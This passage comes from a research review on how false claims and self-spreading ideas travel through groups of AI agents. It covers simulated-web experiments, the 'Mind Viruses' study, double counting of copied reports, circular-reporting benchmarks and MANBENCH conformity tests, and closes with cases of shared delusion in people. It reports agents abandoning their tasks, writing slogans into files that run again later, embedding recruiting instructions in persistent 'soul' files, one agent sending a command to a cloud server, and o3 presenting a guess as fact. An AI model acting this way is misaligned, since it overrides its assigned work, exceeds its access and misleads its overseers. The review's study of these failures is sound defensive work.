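Given these examples, write-back changed the totals surprisingly little. When the researchers stopped the five agents from publishing, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell only from 84.4% to 83.1%. When agents could publish whatever their stance, including rejections, it was 80.4%. But in all three conditions, the source agent kept publishing an article every round. By round 3, it had three articles online, enough to fill every place in the search results on their own. The comparison therefore shows that write-back adds little to a persistent campaign,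 but not what it does for a single mistake that its author never repeats, as in the invented example of the hall that seats 140 people. The closest evidence is that acceptance hardly fell when the source agent stopped midway, but by then its articles were already online.

### Acceptance when nothing contradicts the claim

None of the real pages in the simulated web mentioned the invented things, so none directly contradicted the claims. An agent could not look up Xiaomi's product list or ask IVE's record label; it could only search again for the same sentence. On the real web, most articles that describe an ordinary product in detail are about a product that exists, and a person who read one about a cheap wristband would probably believe it too. Some of the agents' acceptance of the claims was therefore a reasonable response to one-sided evidence.

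This defence has two limits. Agents could always answer "uncertain", and the GPT-5.5 agent in the Rowan case gave good reasons for doing so before it changed its mind. The defence is also weaker when a claim contradicts what a model already knows, at least where an agent took the claim at face value.

A more serious problem is that all 540 claims were false, so an agent that rejected everything it read would get a perfect score despite being useless. Sonnet 5 accepted about a third of them, but without true claims for comparison, nobody can tell whether it was good at spotting falsehoods or just unlikely to accept any claim.

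The experiment in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) deals with some of these problems. The researchers asked groups of agents questions with known answers and gave some agents a misleading passage as though it were part of the task, without instructing any agent to promote it. Other agents received a true passage that supported the right answer, a false passage about something else, an unrelated Wikipedia passage or empty filler of the same length. The comparison separates the effect of a relevant falsehood from that of having more to read. In Yu and colleagues' summary of the result, agents can retain and relay misinformation even when nobody is trying to deceive them, and the outcome depends on who is in the group and how it makes decisions.

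In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), agents that relied only on a shared memory almost always repeated a false belief if nothing contested it, which agrees with the result for the simulated web. But *The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports that one plausible false article at the top of the search results greatly lowered the accuracy of frontier models even when they had access to correct pages. The study tested false articles only in first place, so it doesn't show how much harm one lower in the results would do.

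Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, tracked a true and a false account through a group of agents that had to work out from each other's testimony where an object had ended up. One agent with key information lied about it, and another told the truth. By the second round, the false account had reached 83% of the agents that had only the true one after the first round, while the true account had reached only 38% of those that began with the false one. Among agents that had both, fewer than 45% voted for the truth, so making the correct information available was not enough to correct most of them. The liar had the more important role, which may explain part of the false account's advantage.

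One-sided evidence therefore explains some of the acceptance that Yu and colleagues measured, and probably most of it for claims about ordinary products. Agents might still do poorly with the missing evidence added.

An agent could also report a stance without letting it affect later work. To check this, the researchers ended trials for 260 claims with a request for recommendations, such as which three members of IVE to follow. Opus 5 included the invented name in 15.3% of its answers, GPT-5.5 in 35.5% and Qwen3-32B in 75.8%. When an agent included the name, it usually put it first. Letting the agents search again lowered these figures by only a few points. The agents used the claim for a task that never mentioned it, but they still had access to their notes, messages and search results, so this doesn't show that they would have recommended the wristband a month later.

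### Ideas that make their hosts recruit others

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on. Most of its examples are causes or ideologies, such as protecting whales or putting AI systems in charge of people. An agent can repeat a factual error like the one in the contact list while doing its job, but taking up a cause may require it to abandon that job and start recruiting. The results are useful here mainly because they show how text written by one agent reaches others and survives when their contexts are cleared.

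In the first setting, six coding agents shared a workspace and a queue of programming tasks for 30 turns each. They could send each other direct messages, and each had its own memory file. One agent started out committed to the idea and could only send messages. The other five had ordinary instructions.

The researchers measured adoption from the memory files. At the end of a run, they warned the five agents that their contexts were about to be cleared and gave each a last turn to write down what was important. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. For whale protection, an agent that only retold a story from a message scored 1. To score 3, it had to take up the cause itself, for example by proposing its own conservation measures or building a tool.

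This is a stricter test than asking for a stance. The researchers had also tried judging the whole transcript and questioning agents afterwards, but found these methods noisy. But under this test, an agent that writes nothing down counts as unaffected. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote nothing down in the runs about AI welfare, which the researchers attributed mainly to limited ability.

In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents started a project to preserve whale sounds, wrote code for it and planned to contact researchers, although they had no email. Agents that began with ordinary instructions also recruited each other.

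Harmless causes generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief that AI systems should dominate people spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Some Gemini agents dropped their tasks and wrote slogans into files that would run again later. Seriously harmful actions were rare, though in one of 20 trials an agent sent a command to the cloud provider's server.

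Who could message whom mattered much more here than in the experiment with the simulated web. When the committed agent could message only one other agent, which could then message the rest, few of the others adopted the idea. It usually stopped at the agent in the middle, which did not recruit anyone. The researchers had developed the messages in groups where one agent could reach everyone, which may have made this second step harder. The experiments also differed in where agents could write, which designers can control. In Yu and colleagues' network, a claim could bypass an agent that would not pass it on by spreading through the shared web. The coding agents also shared a workspace, but the committed agent could not write to it.

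### A chain of agents whose contexts are cleared

The second setting tested whether an idea could persist through many handovers. Two agents, each with its own computer, exchanged messages for ten turns each. The researchers then cleared the contexts and paired each agent that had adopted the idea with new agents, keeping only its files. Each agent started with an empty memory file and a "soul" file containing its general instructions, and it could edit both. The program running the agent inserts the soul file into the agent's prompt every time it starts. The setup copies OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents.

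At each step, another model checked whether the new agent's files contained the idea and instructions likely to make the agent recruit others. For ideologies, the researchers also asked the agents questions meant to reveal their views.

Suppose that an agent converts each agent it meets with probability $p$, and that it meets $k$ others. It then makes $pk$ converts on average, and the idea keeps growing if $pk > 1$, or

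$$k > \frac{1}{p}$$

Which file an agent stored the idea in had a large effect on $p$. The researchers measured this for ideas that called for a specific action, such as leaving a cryptocurrency advertisement in a text file. When the idea was in the soul file, an agent converted the next agent 55% of the time, so two meetings per agent would be enough for growth. When it was only in another file, the rate was 17%, and growth would take six meetings. In 68% of those cases, the agent never properly tried to pass the idea on, because it missed or dismissed its own note. These rates come from messages the researchers selected because they spread well, so a typical message would do much worse.

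The same difference probably matters for factual errors, because the Village's agents reread their notes about the contact list at the start of every session.

Ideologies often changed as they spread. Agents merged them with the instructions about being helpful that were already in the default soul file, and reworded them, usually into a form that was easier to accept. A message about the moral status of AI became a practice of treating the next agent as real, and its arguments about rights disappeared. A message about American dominance became a remark about the kind of computer the agents ran on. Both kept spreading after losing most of their original content. Ideologies usually stayed the same when agents copied the text word for word.

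A short factual claim has less to lose. "There is a list of 93 contacts" can pass through several paraphrases unchanged.

Newer or more capable models were not always safer in the chain. Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on any of the ideas, even when the researchers put one into its soul file, and warned the other agent instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action-based ideas as the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

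Agents with no task and no defined character were the easiest to convert. Those with programming work often adopted the idea, but then focused on their leftover files and didn't mention it to anyone. Agents were warier when the researchers told them they were on a social network, and a short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all the spread.

Sonnet 4.6 explained its refusal by comparing the text to a computer worm. This kind of resistance depends on the text including a request to copy it, which a false statement in a project plan doesn't have. Nobody has run the same models through both experiments, so developers can't yet use a model's resistance to self-spreading ideas to predict how readily it would accept a wrong figure.

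### Attempts outside the laboratory

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried to spread ideas through a simulated social network, where agents read and wrote public posts. Some posts persuaded the first agent that read them. But that agent then wrote a vaguer post that mixed in themes from other posts, and no idea that relied on posts alone reached a second agent. This failure is informative because the researchers were trying hard to make the ideas spread.

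They then looked for real cases on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in a collection of about 1.4 million posts up to March 2026. After removing a spam campaign and searching for typical phrases, they had a model pick out posts that tried to make agents spread something. The model found about 2,000 such posts by about 400 authors.

Most of the apparent successes came from a handful of accounts that posted repeatedly. In the best-documented case, a post asked agents to write in a particular forum and to copy the invitation into all their future posts. Seven accounts, probably run by one person, wrote most of the messages there. A few other agents followed the request, but activity fell soon after the seven accounts stopped posting. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer, possibly because it also attracted people.

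The researchers concluded that nothing had spread from agent to agent on a large scale. But they had searched for posts that openly asked to be shared, stored or obeyed, so they would have missed a false fact that agents repeated only because they believed it.

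## Repetition: when copies of one claim are taken for many sources

Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B accepted invented claims more often when more of its search results supported them. Extra copies can raise belief in two ways. A statement may seem truer just because the reader has seen it before. The reader may also count each copy as a separate source of evidence. Telling a reader that five articles come from one author should stop them from counting the articles as five sources, but the statement would still be familiar.

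### Repeated statements seem truer

Psychologists call the effect of familiarity the illusory truth effect, which Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first demonstrated in 1977. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026), college students rated 60 statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. They rated statements that were repeated in later sessions as more valid than those that appeared only once, whether the statements were true or false. *That's just like, your opinion, man* quotes one of the false statements: "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies".

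*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and, after correcting for small studies with inflated results, estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. This is a small effect, but researchers have found it in people aged 5 to 80 and for trivia, headlines, rumours and marketing claims. It is less reliable for extremely implausible statements. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people saw statements up to 27 times and rated them truer the more often they had seen them.

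Prior knowledge does not fully protect people from the illusory truth effect. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found the effect both for information that participants already knew and for information they didn't, according to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. Repetition can also increase belief in claims that go against a person's convictions, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports.

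The usual explanation for why people believe repeated claims more is that they process a familiar sentence more easily and mistake the ease for a sign of truth. Nobody knows whether anything similar happens in a language model, and test results differ between models. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) found the effect in text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model.

Bouleimen and colleagues tested four newer but small models. Each model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest and sentiment. The researchers included the last three because a general preference for familiar material would raise all four ratings.

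On a seven-point scale, Gemma-3-4b rated repeated statements 0.98 points higher for truth, a bigger rise than for any other quality. Qwen2.5-7B raised its truth ratings by 1.01 points but its importance ratings by 1.18, which looks more like general familiarity. Llama-3.1-8B raised its truth ratings by only 0.10 points, and GPT-5-nano didn't raise them at all. The effect varies widely between models and is at most about one point, so it is unlikely to explain why whole groups of agents accept invented facts, and miscounting sources can do far more damage.

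### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose an agent gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19. It then reads a report that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the agent should multiply the odds by four. They become 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%, so the claim is still probably false.

Four copies of the report then arrive. If the agent treats all five as independent, it multiplies the odds by four each time:

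$$\frac{1}{19} \times 4^5 = \frac{1024}{19}, \qquad \frac{1024}{1024 + 19} \approx 98\%$$

With two reports it would be at 46%, and with three at 77%. It should stay at 17%, because once the first report existed, the copies would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it.

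Many reports fall somewhere between copies and independent evidence. Two agents that read the same long document may each notice something the other missed. For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula. If the errors of any two estimates have correlation $\rho$, then $k$ estimates are worth

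$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five estimates are worth 1.67, and no number of them is ever worth more than two. Shao and colleagues also worked out exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and one if they are copies.

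Counting each source once is therefore exactly right only for copies. Shao and colleagues gave models the reports and all the information needed to calculate the correct probability, then added an instruction to count each source once. In the 744 cases where the reports had uncorrelated errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly. Their answers got worse by almost exactly the error that following the rule produces, so their original answers must have been close to correct. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers worse when the errors were uncorrelated and better when the reports were copies.

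The best current models can therefore do this calculation when someone tells them how the reports depend on each other. Agents reading a shared document or a page of search results rarely have that information.

When reports are not independent, adding more of them can make a conclusion worse. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had a language-model agent extract estimates from synthetic documents and combined them with a formula that assumed independence. With one report, the resulting range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports from the same source, that fell to 26%, because the range had narrowed as if 32 separate sources agreed. When the reports came from 16 independent sources, the formula did about as well as formulas that allowed for dependence.

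### How models treat copies

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether models count copies of one claim as separate sources. They showed four models false claims about invented people, with reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. When no report accompanied the claims, no model accepted more than 1% of them.

| Model | One report (%) | Three copies (%) | Ten copies (%) | Three different wordings (%) | Three copies with a note that they share one source (%) |
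| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 44 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 50 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 100 | 0 |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated reprints as confirmation, and a note explaining that the reports were reprints made no significant difference. The outlets' names also affected them. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Both models believed a claim less often when they saw ten identical copies than when they saw three. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models discount exact repetitions, so sending a group many copies of the same text may be a poor way to persuade it.

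Repeating identical text had less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rise in its acceptance rate from 64% to 76% could be chance. But three different wordings persuaded it every time. This is a problem for groups of agents, because in write-back an agent publishes the claim in its own words. With the note, Pro accepted none of the claims, and it also rejected true claims about invented people. If it had treated the three copies as one report, it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did with a single report. It apparently treated the note as a warning against the story rather than a correction of the count.

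These are not the newest models, and the experimenters supplied the information about sources, whereas an agent reading ordinary material would first have to find the copies. Metales and colleagues used a program that compares wording to check 200,000 English news articles, and found a near-copy in another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is higher, since many of the copied articles were missing from the sample. When three language models reworded 200 articles each, the program detected none of the reworded versions as copies.

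Repetition can also outweigh the quality of a source. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, products and places. The models generally preferred claims from a government body or newspaper to claims from a private person or social media user, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrasing evidence already given could change models' answers. Larger models changed their answers less, and openly conflicting evidence weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

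### Circular reporting

Copies are most misleading when they cite one another. Suppose a shared plan gives a hall's capacity as 400 without a source. One agent repeats the figure in the group chat. Another agent, tidying up the plan, adds "capacity confirmed in chat" and a link to the message. The plan now cites a message that took its figure from the plan, which is known as circular reporting. Each agent did something ordinary, but a later reader who follows the citation finds another agent giving the same figure. The reader has to ask where the message got its number to discover that no agent looked at the hall's website.

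*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models notice when several pages depend on a single weak source. Each of its 100 scenarios has five pages about something invented. In one, all five pages give 1204 as the founding year of "Veramoor", but the citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. A model fails if its answer presents the claim as established.

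GPT-4o-mini failed in 96 of the 100 scenarios, GPT-4o in 72 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29. GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models failed in at most five each. These five models accepted 79 to 100% of similar claims that had independent records behind them, so they were not refusing everything. When the worst models failed, they usually gave agreement among several sources as their reason.

A forum post that admits to guessing is easy to distrust, which makes the low failure rates less reassuring. Jiao and colleagues therefore rewrote all the pages in the same neutral style and changed only the citations, so that the pages depended on either one origin or two. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of 100 cases with one origin and 93 with two. The figures were 12 and 71 for o3, and 0 and 50 for Claude Opus 4.8. The other nine models responded little or not at all to the citations. Among them,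 Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 53 claims with one origin and 62 with two, and GPT-4o accepted every claim in both conditions.

Sonnet had evidently been reacting to the doubtful tone of the forum post. Agents often express no doubt when they are mistaken. When o3 told the other Village agents about its list of 93 contacts, it didn't mention that it was guessing.

Some models could detect the problem but didn't account for it in their answers. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it recognised the weak or circular sourcing in 97 of the 100 original scenarios. When it then had to answer the question from its own written summary of the pages, it presented the claim as established in 76. The test was easier than most real cases because every page showed what it cited, whereas a sentence in a team's plan often cites nothing.

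### Groups that agree on a wrong answer

In the experiments with copies, models read reports, but other researchers have put an agent in a conversation with agents that all support the same wrong answer. Xu, An and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this, MANBENCH, in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*. They named the problem after the Mandela effect, in which many people share a false memory, such as that of Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s.

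MANBENCH has 4,838 multiple-choice questions from 20 tasks, covering history, common misconceptions, general knowledge and specialist subjects. The agent first answers each question alone. It then hears other agents argue for the most plausible wrong option and answers again. In a "generic" group, the other agents have no roles and take turns supporting the wrong answer. In a "role-based" group, one agent introduces the wrong answer, one adds invented details, one stresses that everybody agrees, one speaks as an expert, and one expresses doubt before agreeing.

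The agent answers either at once, in the same conversation, or later. In the delayed version, it condenses the conversation into a short summary of beliefs and answers with only that summary as background. The main measure is the reality shift rate, the share of questions answered correctly alone that the agent gets wrong after hearing the group:

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{right alone, wrong after the group}}{\text{right alone}}$$

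The table shows this rate in three of the four conditions, along with each model's errors when it answered alone.

| Model | Wrong when alone (%) | Shift, generic group, at once (%) | Shift, role-based group, at once (%) | Shift, generic group, from summary (%) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20 | 15 | 35 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 18 | 27 | 31 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 38 | 47 | 30 |
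| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 40 | 49 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 46 | 56 | 37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32 | 53 | 62 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 53 | 64 | 49 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 31 | 53 | 49 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 | 61 | 48 | 43 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 45 | 62 | 99 | 85 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 67 | 69 | 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 68 | 67 | 50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 | 69 | 65 | 52 |

Every model gave up many correct answers. When the models answered at once, role-based groups were more persuasive than generic ones for nine of the 13. Xu and colleagues name DeepSeek as the only exception, but their figures also show the opposite pattern for Llama3.3-70B and two of the Qwen models. Their results for role-based groups with a summary contradict each other. GPT-5 reportedly got 39% of the questions wrong while losing only 1.7% of its correct answers, but a loss that small would allow an error rate of at most 19%.

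Greater knowledge gave the models little protection. Alone, they got only 9% of the general-knowledge questions wrong, but generic groups overturned 48% of their correct answers. On specialist subjects, role-based groups overturned 67%.

Answering from a summary weakened the generic group's influence on every model except Llama3.1-8B. This seems to conflict with cases in which a belief became firmer once agents had written it down, but MANBENCH asks about facts the model already knew, so its own knowledge can still contradict the summary. Agents had no such knowledge that could contradict o3's contact list.

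Xu and colleagues also varied the number of agents, using GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single agent arguing for the wrong answer overturned about 37% of correct answers. Seven agents in a generic group overturned about 56%, and adding more made little difference. A single agent therefore accounted for most of the effect, and repetition added about 19 percentage points. With role-based groups, the effect peaked at six agents. With nine or more, the models made fewer errors than they had alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a well-coordinated group looked suspicious, and prompts that encouraged suspicion also reduced the effect.

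MANBENCH is close to a worst case, because all the other agents are wrong on purpose and make up evidence. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) studied six different agents that exchanged answers to factual questions over five rounds. Jamshidi estimated an effective reproduction number of 1.08 without defences, just high enough for false claims to keep spreading.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced an earlier benchmark, BenchForm, which uses reasoning problems and several patterns of interaction between agents to examine conformity, the tendency to go along with others. According to Xu and colleagues, such work measures simple conformity within one conversation, and MANBENCH adds the persuasive false evidence and the memory step.

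A model may conform even when no other agents are involved. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that repeated assertions could sway a model as much as several distinct speakers. A reference presented as retrieved from a document was as persuasive as a panel of experts, while calling the source a "random string" lowered its influence. The study's working hypothesis is that models count each repetition of a claim as further independent evidence. If so, much of what looks like an agent yielding to its peers is the double counting from the 5% example.

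### When agreement is good evidence

An agent that ignored agreement would often be wrong. If five agents each have an independent 70% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, their majority is right 84% of the time. The 98% in the earlier calculation would have been correct if the five reports had been independent. Agreement on a detailed answer can be even stronger evidence. Five agents that separately misread a web page are unlikely to all come up with 400 seats, so if they agree on that number, either it is right or their mistakes have a common cause.

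Agreement deserves this weight when the agents searched separately and their errors are not correlated. Separate searches are not enough if they all lead to the same page, or if the agents run the same model and so tend to misread what they find in the same way. Jiao and colleagues cite the anthropologist Dan Sperber and colleagues, who argue that a belief shared by many people is additional evidence only if they reached it independently. Even then, agreement between two guesses does not establish that they are right.

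Voting does not remove an error that the agents share. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents read the same feed, and the group's acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% both under majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the conclusions.

Bara proved that a method that uses only the reports cannot in general tell whether agents copied a claim or confirmed it independently, since identical reports can come from one source or from several. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) similarly shows that when agents share the same internal representation of the material, no statistic computed from their outputs can tell a correct consensus from a wrong one.

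Looking for similar wording is a poor substitute for knowing where reports came from. Bara tested a method that grouped similar reports to estimate how many sources they came from. Changing how the reports presented their content shifted the estimate by 1.43 sources on average. Quadrupling the actual number of sources shifted it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from no change.

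## What shared delusion in people shows

A false belief can pass from one person to another without any copies or apparent second sources. Psychiatrists have described an extreme form of this, called folie à deux ("madness of two") or shared psychotic disorder, since the nineteenth century. A person with a delusion, which is a false belief held firmly whatever the evidence, passes it on to a close companion. The first person is called the inducer. In the classic description, the disorder results from dominance and isolation, which are also two suspected causes of the spread of false beliefs among agents.

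### The classic description

The French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret introduced the term in 1877. Bhutani and Huremovic (2021), in *Folie a Deux*, list their three conditions:

1. A more active and intelligent person imposes the delusion on a more passive and less intelligent one.
2. The two live closely together without outside influence.
3. The delusion is fairly plausible and draws on common experiences, hopes and fears.

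A medical thesis from Geneva, Pronier's *Étude sur la contagion de la folie* (1892), adds that for Lasègue and Falret the delusion also had to suit the companion's wishes or interests. According to *Crime and Folie À Deux* (2018), they thought the companion was merely "absurdly credulous", not truly ill, and saw the condition as social rather than psychiatric. On this view, the companion is an ordinary listener with a very unreliable informant. An agent that reads another agent's notes is in roughly the same position.

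Other psychiatrists described companions who did not fit this picture, and in 1942 Gralnick sorted the cases into four subtypes:

- **Imposed psychosis** is the form Lasègue and Falret described. The companion does not resist the delusion, and gives it up after separation from the inducer.
- **Communicated psychosis** develops after the companion has resisted for a long time. The companion then keeps the delusion even after separation.
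- **Simultaneous psychosis** appears in both people at once, usually after a shared trigger.
- **Induced psychosis** occurs when someone who already has delusions adopts new ones from another person.

Most of these distinctions are older than Gralnick's review, and Pronier had already applied them to 104 cases. Some companions in those cases resisted the delusion for only two or three days, others for weeks and several for months. Pronier thought that living with the ill person wore relatives down through fear, sleepless nights, nursing and constant arguments.

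The current American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, no longer has a separate diagnosis for the condition, but its description still refers to a "dominant partner".

### A family in quarantine

*Folie à Deux in the Setting of COVID-19 Quarantine* (Baez Nuñez, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) describes a middle-aged man who lived with his parents. He had recovered from COVID-19 before the quarantine began. After it began, he became convinced that the neighbours were sending microwave shocks into his brain and heart. He had headaches and palpitations and felt the shocks. About a week later, his elderly mother believed the same thing.

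The mother and son began sleeping outside their bedrooms under tin foil. They otherwise looked after themselves as usual. After several weeks, the mother tried to report the neighbours to the police. The police investigated, found nothing to support the accusation, and decided that she and her son needed a medical evaluation.

The father had spent the whole quarantine in the same home but never shared the belief. He told the doctors that neither his wife nor his son had shown such symptoms before. The doctors judged that neither patient was an immediate danger to anyone and recommended outpatient treatment. With the father's agreement, they sent the mother and son home together. Baez Nuñez and colleagues report no follow-up.

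The case fits the condition that people live closely together and cut off from others, but isolation can't be the whole explanation, because the father was just as isolated and didn't share the delusion. His disagreement didn't stop the mother from accepting it. There is also little sign that the son dominated her. He had been unemployed for most of his life and spent most of his time at home. He had made psychiatric visits for reasons he couldn't remember, while she reported no psychiatric history. Baez Nuñez and colleagues suggest that her age may have made her more vulnerable.

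They believed theirs was the first such case from the quarantine, but *Folie a deux. On the subject of a case identified during confinement* (Alvarado Dafonte, Soldado Rodriguez and Coca Cruz, 2021) had already described a Spanish couple who thought their neighbours were watching them and meant them harm. The couple said two of their children thought so too.

### What the collected cases show

Three reviews have gathered enough published cases to compare with the classic description. Silveira and Seeman (1995), in *Shared psychotic disorder*, covered reports from 1942 to 1993. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, continued the search to 2005, found 64 more cases and included the 42 that met their criteria. Vigo, Ilzarbe and colleagues (2018), in *Shared psychotic disorder in children and young people*, covered only cases involving people under 18.

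| Review | Cases | Relationship | Socially isolated |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Silveira and Seeman | 61 pairs | 90.2% couples, siblings, or parent and child | 67.3% of pairs |
| Arnone and colleagues | 42 pairs | 41 of 42 within the close family | 27 of 42 pairs (64%) |
| Vigo and colleagues | 30 families with 48 affected children | Most companions were parents', children's or siblings' close kin | 76.2% of the children who were companions |

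Arnone and colleagues put the rate of isolation in the older cases at 84%, but the abstract of the original review gives 67.3%, and *Folie à Deux and the Courts* also gives just over two-thirds.

The reviews support the idea that the two people are usually close and often isolated, but they give less support to the idea that the companion is passive. Arnone and colleagues found a passive personality mentioned for only five of their 42 companions. Other reports may have left it out, but the trait is unlikely to have been striking in most cases. The largest group was married or unmarried couples, with the man as inducer in 12 pairs and the woman in 10. In two of the eight parent-child pairs, the child was the inducer.

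Sometimes nobody can tell who influenced whom. Bhutani and Huremovic treated a 47-year-old woman who was in hospital for a stomach infection and demanded protection from the FBI. Her mother, who had been staying in her room, insisted that the room was bugged. The daughter had told her mother about a supposed crime, which would make the daughter the source of the delusion, but she may have been elaborating on a belief of her mother's. During the interview they argued, and control passed back and forth between them. The daughter stopped making her demands when she realised they were attracting psychiatrists, and she went home. The doctors couldn't tell whether her beliefs had changed too, and the same uncertainty applies to the stances that agents declare.

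Influence can also run in both directions. In *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* (2022), Schopfer and Eshmawey describe a mother and daughter in Geneva who had lived in near-total seclusion for ten years, until an electrician came to do repairs and called an ambulance. The mother was clearly dominant. She directed her daughter's answers, and the daughter was severely malnourished and had been giving her own food to her mother. But the daughter reinforced her mother's delusions when she visited her on the ward, so the staff had to limit the visits.

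The reviews also contradict the idea that the companion is otherwise healthy. In 12 of the 42 pairs that Arnone and colleagues studied, the companion had another diagnosis, which was schizophrenia in six cases. Silveira and Seeman found that dementia, depression and intellectual disability were common among companions. Arnone and colleagues suggest that the inducer may only trigger an illness that the companion would have developed anyway. Shared genes could then explain why the condition runs in families.

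That explanation doesn't cover everyone. Thirty of the 42 companions had no other diagnosis, and 22 of the pairs were couples, who are not normally blood relatives. *Folie À Trois* describes a patient who shared a delusion with both her sister and another patient on her psychiatric ward.

### Whether separation is enough

If the companion is merely credulous, separating them from the inducer should cure them. *Folie a deux* (Haqqi, Ali and colleagues, 2012) describes the clearest supporting case, a woman and her teenage son treated in Karachi who both believed that her husband was persecuting them. The son went to live with relatives in another city and took no medication. His delusions faded and his schoolwork improved.

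A similar attempt at separation in Kerala failed. A mother had believed for eight years that her neighbours were trying to kill her and her son with poison and witchcraft, and the son had believed it for four. Suresh Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005), in *Folie à deux*, put them in separate wards and withheld medication from the son for nearly a week to see whether separation alone would help. He got worse, so they started medication, and he recovered fully within a month. He then moved in with an uncle and was still well ten months later.

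Most other reports can't separate the effect of distance from that of drugs. Shaikh and Lai (2022), in *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters*, report that one twin improved markedly on her second day in a different unit, but doctors started her on an antipsychotic that same day. One small dose is unlikely to have worked so quickly. Her family also said her delusions grew stronger near her sister and that she denied having any when they were apart. Andrea, Zsuzsanna and Ibolya Anna (2026), in *Folie à deux*, describe a son in rural Hungary who recovered within days of leaving his mother, but he was also receiving medication and had a history of schizophrenia. In the Geneva case, the mother recovered better than the daughter, although in the classic description the companion does better.

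The closest thing to a comparison comes from the cases involving children. Doctors initially separated 18 of 45 children from the adults involved, and Vigo and colleagues found that their symptoms had the same outcome as the other children's. This doesn't show that separation is useless, because doctors may have separated the children who were most ill.

Arnone and colleagues conclude that separation is often insufficient, partly because doctors so often gave companions medication. Of the 42 companions, 13 received medication together with separation and eight received separation only. These figures show which treatments doctors chose, but they don't show which ones worked, because a doctor who prescribes drugs on the first day can't find out whether separation would have been enough.

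Even successful separations are often temporary. The Hungarian mother and son were too poor to live anywhere but their old home, and the Geneva women were living together again when their doctors wrote the report.

### Why the cases say little about causes

All these findings come from patients whom a doctor diagnosed and chose to write about. Schopfer and Eshmawey cite estimates that the condition accounts for 1.7 to 2.6% of psychiatric admissions, but many affected pairs never see a psychiatrist. *Folie à deux* (Marotte and Dantin, 2026) still describes its frequency as hard to assess and the literature as mainly case studies. *'Come share my world' of 'madness'* (Menculini, Moretti and Tortorella, 2020) found that only nine of 834 records met its criteria, and their treatment results conflicted.

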